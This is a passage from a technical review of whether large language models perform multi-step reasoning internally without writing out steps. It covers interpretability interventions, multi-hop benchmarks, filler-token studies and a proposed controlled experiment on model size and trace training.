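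Each word in the vocabulary now has a direction in the hidden state at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that combine a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The researchers compare it to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as a space that many brain processes can access. Information becomes available for reasoning and speech by entering it. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and the research changed partly in response to their questions.

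Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also used Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" without changing the rest of the hidden state, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

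They repeated this for 50 two-hop questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the swap in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is a much broader test than the Dallas example. The results provide little evidence about the effect of size alone, because the experiment did not hold the models' training fixed and the rate did not rise from Sonnet to Opus.

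Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer 8, the two swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space was special or one of several places that hold the same information. They trained probes for the unstated intermediate result on 90 questions and split what each probe found into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the J-space. Most of what a probe detects may therefore contribute little to the answer.

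### Several steps, several uses

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 and then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values matter at the depths where the lens shows them. The three steps depend on one another and occur in successive layers of one forward pass. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of such an order in Llama 3.1 8B, but one example can't show whether size explains the difference.

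The lens can also reveal a calculation the model does while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at later layers. Across a wider set of such tasks, the requested concept tended to appear more often in larger models. These readings show that the values were present, although the model didn't need them to copy the sentence.

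To test reuse, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked for different facts about the first. When they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps across 16 types of question, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't match the directions for their names.

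Some uses of the same information bypass the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the author the model named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The lens could therefore miss a well-practised procedure.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. Removing them across the widest range reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. On GSM8K, the removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the written steps hold the intermediate results that the J-space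 would otherwise hold.

The experiment's design may explain part of this difference. The researchers did not remove the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the model writes its steps, it is often about to write the number it has just computed, so the direction for that number would remain.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A failed swap could mean that the model doesn't use the intermediate result, or that the lens has captured only part of it.

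### What a decisive study would look like

These methods can identify intermediate results in large models and show that the models use them. They can't yet show that larger size or training on traces produced these results, because the released models differ in many other ways. To test that, researchers would have to train models that differ only in size or only in whether they were trained on traces.

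The models would vary in depth and width separately, with several sets of random initial weights for each shape. Each shape would have two versions trained on the same problems and answers, one with written steps and one with unrelated text of the same length, so that both had equal training computation. Both would also be trained to answer a separate set of problems immediately. Otherwise, a model trained on traces might fail the test just because the format was new.

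The researchers would state in advance what each intervention should do. For example, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they would replace the model's internal representation of 21 with that of 30 from another problem, which should change the answer from 49 to 67. Replacing it with the representation of 21 from 9 + 12 should leave the answer at 49. The score would be the share of all test problems where the model gives the exact predicted answer, minus the share where it does so after random changes of the same strength. Counting all problems would avoid the bias of publishing only successful cases.

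To test transfer, they would identify the responsible parts on written arithmetic and then use the same parts, without redefining them, on new tasks. They could paste the same 30 into a story about boxes of apples, or into a table of costs, and check again for 67. Disabling those parts should hurt performance on the new tasks more than disabling other parts of similar importance. Testing longer chains and reordered steps would help rule out shortcuts, and examining saved versions of each model would show when in training the parts formed, as in Nanda and colleagues' work.

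The measuring tool may work less well on some models than on others. Circuit tracing left a larger error in Haiku than in the 18-layer model. A larger model could therefore seem to have no procedure only because the tool missed it. To test the tool, researchers could train an extra model of each size, directly rewarding it for computing the intermediate values as Bai and colleagues did, and check that the tool finds those values.

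If the intervention and transfer scores rose with depth only in models trained on traces, learning a procedure would depend on both depth and traces. If the scores rose equally with and without trace training, depth would be enough. If immediate answers improved but these scores didn't, that would suggest that the deeper models relied on more memorised answers and shortcuts, or that they used a mechanism the tool can't detect.

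Researchers have done each part separately, at least in a limited form.

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models of several sizes | Hanna and Ameisen on planning in Qwen 3; Gurnee and colleagues on three Claude models | Depth, width and training data varied one at a time |
| The same problems with and without traces | Pengmei and colleagues, with 12 layers | Immediate answers from the trace-trained models, and larger models |
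| Interventions on predicted values | Lindsey and colleagues on Dallas; Gurnee and colleagues on 50 two-hop questions | The same test on models trained alike |
| Transfer to new tasks | The addition feature in citations; the country swaps | Tasks chosen in advance, and a comparison across sizes |

Liang and Pan's control experiment, which compared training with and without written steps, comes closest to combining these parts, but their network had three layers and learned a single task.

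## Testing large models by withholding the written steps

A behavioural test needs only a model's answers, whereas changing its hidden states requires access to its weights, which the developers of most leading models don't give to outsiders. The experimenter asks questions that take several dependent steps, doesn't let the model write out the steps, and records how accuracy changes as the number of steps increases and as the models get larger.

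In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (CoT is short for "chain of thought"), Greenblatt (2026) makes longer questions by nesting shorter ones. The table shows how one such question is built from his templates.

| Hops | What the question adds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the atomic number of lanthanum? | 57 |
| 2 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus that number? | Albert Camus |
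| 3 | On what day of the month was that person born? | 7 |
| 4 | Which element has that atomic number? | nitrogen |

On the four-hop version, the model has to reply "nitrogen" straight away, without writing 57, Camus or 7.

### What can distort the scores

A model may answer correctly because it memorised the answer or guessed from frequent associations. Greenblatt makes memorisation unlikely by combining unrelated facts, such as facts about lanthanum and Camus, which few texts connect. Guessing can still work on some questions. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year someone was born will sometimes be right if it always answers "United States". Greenblatt therefore chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%.

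A model can do some of the intermediate steps in the wording of its answer. If it replies "Camus was born on the 7th", it has written the bridge entity and gained several extra forward passes before the number. Experimenters can prevent this by limiting the length of the reply or judging only how it begins. They also have to switch off any reasoning the model does by default. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

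Unfamiliar prompts can make a model look worse than it is, especially one trained to write long traces. On questions that require adding two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right when the prompt contained no worked examples. When Greenblatt repeated the question five times, it got 84.7%. He says he doesn't know why repetition helps so much. It may have made the task clearer or given the model more positions to compute in.

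### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, compared three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested each hop separately, using internal measurements together with the model's output probabilities. They didn't score answers as right or wrong because a model can combine two facts even when it has the second one wrong.

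To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then checked whether this recall score was higher than in a prompt about the singer of "Thriller". In a second version, they kept the song in the comparison prompt but changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state $x$ in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

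$\hat x = x + \alpha \nabla_x \text{Recall}(x)$.

If the model uses the bridge entity, a small nudge should bring its predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness as

$-\tfrac12 H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac12 H(p_1, p_2)$,

where $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the next-token probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the two sets of probabilities disagree. The table gives the share of prompts with the expected change, at the best layer for each model. Chance is 50%.

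| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song (%) | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Recall is higher than with another relation (%) | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| More recall brings the predictions closer (%) | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The larger models recalled the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it. Meta trained all three models on the same amount of text, so extra data can't explain the improvement in recall, but depth and width grew together, so their effects can't be separated. In the smallest model, the two hops succeeded on 71% and 64% of prompts, and both succeeded on 46%. If the hops were unrelated, both would succeed on about 45%, so success at one barely predicts success at the other.

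The averages cover very different kinds of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second hop worked in more than 80% of cases at every size. But the number of question types above 80% fell from 10 of 52 in the smallest model to 5 in the largest.

The result for the second hop could partly reflect how Yang and colleagues measured it. The nudge makes the hidden state more like one that would output "Stevie". A model may use a different representation of a person to look up another fact, as Balesni and colleagues suggested for their fine-tuned models, and the nudge would then miss the lookup. The test also counts any movement in the right direction, however small, so 61% doesn't mean the model answers 61% of the questions by combining facts.

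### Countries and years

The same five researchers then built SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to exclude shortcuts, and described it in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, July 2025). They removed questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from only part of the question.

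They report latent composability, which is accuracy on the two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts. If a model knows both facts for 900 of 1,000 questions and correctly answers 450 of those 900 without writing the middle step, its latent composability is 50%. Without this restriction, a larger model would score higher just by knowing more facts.

The best models reached about 80% when the middle answer was a country but only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about the host of the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If the models had one general procedure for chaining any two known facts, the type of middle answer should matter much less. The models did much better overall when they wrote out the steps.

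The gap may arise because texts use countries and years differently. Many sentences start from a country and give its capital, president or currency, while a year more often comes at the end, as the date of something. The experiments with invented facts suggest that a network can use a fact as a second step only if it has seen the fact used that way in training. Another possibility is that the models often never work out the year. The researchers probed the hidden states and found the middle answer more often in the kinds of questions with higher composability. This is only a correlation, and both explanations could be true.

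### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used another method to keep models from writing out their reasoning. In a typical item, the model must do an unrelated task, such as explaining photosynthesis, in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller. The model has to solve the problem before it writes its first word, because that word must already be in the correct language.

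The benchmark covers eight kinds of reasoning, including causal, spatial and social problems. Each kind has 250 items in two orders, for a total of 4,000. The correct language for the reply is never English, so the model also has to overcome its tendency to reply in the language of the prompt. Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models in April 2025 and left out models trained to write long reasoning before they answer.

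GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75%, followed by Grok-2 with 67%. Most of the small models scored between 12% and 40%. But within the Llama 3.1 family, the 405B model scored 65.6% and the 70B model scored 65.4%, so nearly six times as many parameters made almost no difference.

A score below 50% is worse than choosing between the two languages at random, so the small models must often have stayed in English, perhaps even when they had solved the problem. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well each model follows an unusual instruction.

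A model that always switched language would score 100% on the main test, so Hagendorff and Fabi also ran 800 items in which English was the right choice. The models averaged 86.5%, which the researchers take as evidence against heuristics, but a model that preferred English would also do well on these items. If a model ignored the problem and switched on a fixed share of items, its two scores would add up to 100%. Llama 3.1 405B would reach about 152% if its reversed score was near the average, so it must have used the content of many problems. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 21.7% on the main test, the same calculation gives 108%, barely above the 100% that a fixed preference for English would produce.

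Hagendorff and Fabi also made the arithmetic harder by using larger numbers. The model had to answer in English if a stated sum was right, but the sum was always wrong, so a model could again score perfectly by switching languages every time. GPT-4.5 averaged 95%, with little decline as the numbers grew. GPT-4o mini averaged 86%, far above its 40% on the main benchmark, and the researchers suspect that it used a shortcut. Larger numbers don't necessarily require more steps, so the test can't show how long a chain of steps the models can follow.

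Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that a model's active parameter count matters more than its total parameter count, which would explain the weaker results of some models with expert blocks. Their data don't fit this well. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout both have 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick scored 64.9% and Scout 11.5%. Hagendorff and Fabi also classify Qwen2.5-72B as a model with expert blocks, but it uses all its parameters for every token.

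### Adding hops in newer models

Greenblatt's results from January 2026 show how the accuracy of immediate answers changes as the number of steps increases. The table gives each model's accuracy with the best prompt he found for it.

| | 2 hops (%) | 3 hops (%) | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 | near chance |

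A two-hop question requires one join between facts and a three-hop question requires two. If each join independently succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get roughly 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the observed 34%. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives about 10%, and the observed score is 7%. Memorised answers would probably produce a steeper decline from two hops to three, because far fewer texts contain the result of combining three unrelated facts than of combining two.

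With four hops, however, Gemini 3 Pro should still get about 22% right. Its drop to near chance suggests that something else fails. The model may not have enough layers for the last lookup, or the longer questions may use less familiar facts. Greenblatt found that Opus 4 got 52% of two-hop questions right with better-known facts, instead of 31%.

He also added a single step while keeping the kind of fact nearly the same. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two numbers it had to recall, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, in 89% of cases. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 36%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 86% to 7%. These models can presumably name an element from its atomic number, so the difficulty lies in doing so when they have just computed that number.

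When Greenblatt supplied a table of all the possible answers for each hop and repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly and four-hop problems more than 75% of the time. So it has enough layers to do four lookups in a row when the facts are in the prompt. The small networks showed the same difference between prompted and stored facts.

Newer models do better overall, but Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, on the main set of questions. The developers haven't published the sizes of these models, so the gains could come from size, data or training.

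### Extra positions without written steps

For Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the table, Greenblatt put filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer. Without the filler, the model scored 46% instead of 60% on two-hop questions and 18% instead of 34% on three-hop questions.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed how such tokens can help. The main task is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 0 in both places. The model can use each dot to add one pair in one layer and, in the next layer, check for a third item that brings the total to zero. The list's six pairs don't depend on each other, so six dots can process them all at once.

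Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on this task. It reached 100% accuracy with dots and did much worse without them, even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items. But dots, like the blank tokens discussed earlier, add only parallel computation, so the transformer stays within TC⁰.

The model learned to use dots only when its training data also included traces that listed the pair sums in a fixed, parallel order. It didn't learn this from traces in which each step depended on earlier results, as in most human solutions. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests from 2023 in which dots didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on ordinary questions.

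Some large models now benefit without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters, and Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion. Both models' weights are public.

| Accuracy without and with filler (%) | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Last letter of a state's capital | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
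| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to write out its reasoning, also improved with filler when the experimenters suppressed that reasoning. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on the letter task but nothing on addition, so a large model doesn't necessarily benefit.

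The gain on equations looks surprising, because the steps depend on each other. For example, finding 3da − 79 from ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 requires computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find where DeepSeek V3 held these values. Without filler, they appeared in order through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order by layer, but spread across the dots. In written solutions, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The chain probably already fits into the layers without filler, and the extra positions seem to let the model carry it out more reliably rather than make it longer.

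Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored attention data at the dots from one problem into another. For questions that add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, this raised the donor problem's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the model's predictions. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carry information the answer depends on, though usually not enough to determine it alone. When DeepSeek failed to add two facts, both facts were often readable at the dots but the sum was missing.

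### Why records set with traces don't settle the question

Most published scores for leading models come from tests that don't limit how much the models write. A model can set a record on these tests by choosing better steps, checking its work or writing more, without doing any more computation in each forward pass.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. For each model, they estimated how long a person needs for the problems that the model solves half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. They also measured difficulty without human times, using the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each problem. GPT-5.5 could solve half of the problems for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

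The human-time figure doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Over four years, the length of the tasks would grow about 15-fold at the first rate and 260-fold at the second. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

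Three minutes of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of internal steps. A person may spend the time recalling a fact that a model retrieves at once, and the benchmarks include some questions of that kind. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human times, and Opus 4.5 estimated all of those in *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, Redwood Research's earlier test on easy mathematics problems. The 14 models differ in data and training as well as size, so the trend can't isolate the effect of size.

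### The pattern that would favour a procedure

A larger model can seem to reason better because it recalls more facts. If a small model recalls 80% of the facts in a test and a large one recalls 95%, the small one will recall all three facts for about 51% of three-hop questions and the large one for about 86%. The large model would then do much better even if both were equally good at combining facts. A fair comparison uses only questions for which both models recall every fact and no training text is likely to state the answer.

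On those questions, the two explanations predict different results.

| | Wider memory | A general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of known facts | near guessing at every size | improve with size |
| Common and rare combinations | gains mostly on common ones | similar gains on both |
| Different kinds of middle answer | each kind improves separately | most kinds improve together |
| One more step | often a drop to guessing | a similar proportional loss each time, up to some limit |
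| More layers at the same width | no consistent effect on that limit | the limit moves to longer chains |

The last row matters most to the question of scale, because a wider model could also become more reliable at each step without following longer chains. The flat second-hop results for Llama 2 and the gap between countries and years are more consistent with separate, patchy abilities than with a single procedure. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two and three hops match the pattern a single procedure would produce, but Google hasn't published the model's depth, and there is no shallower version trained on the same data for comparison.
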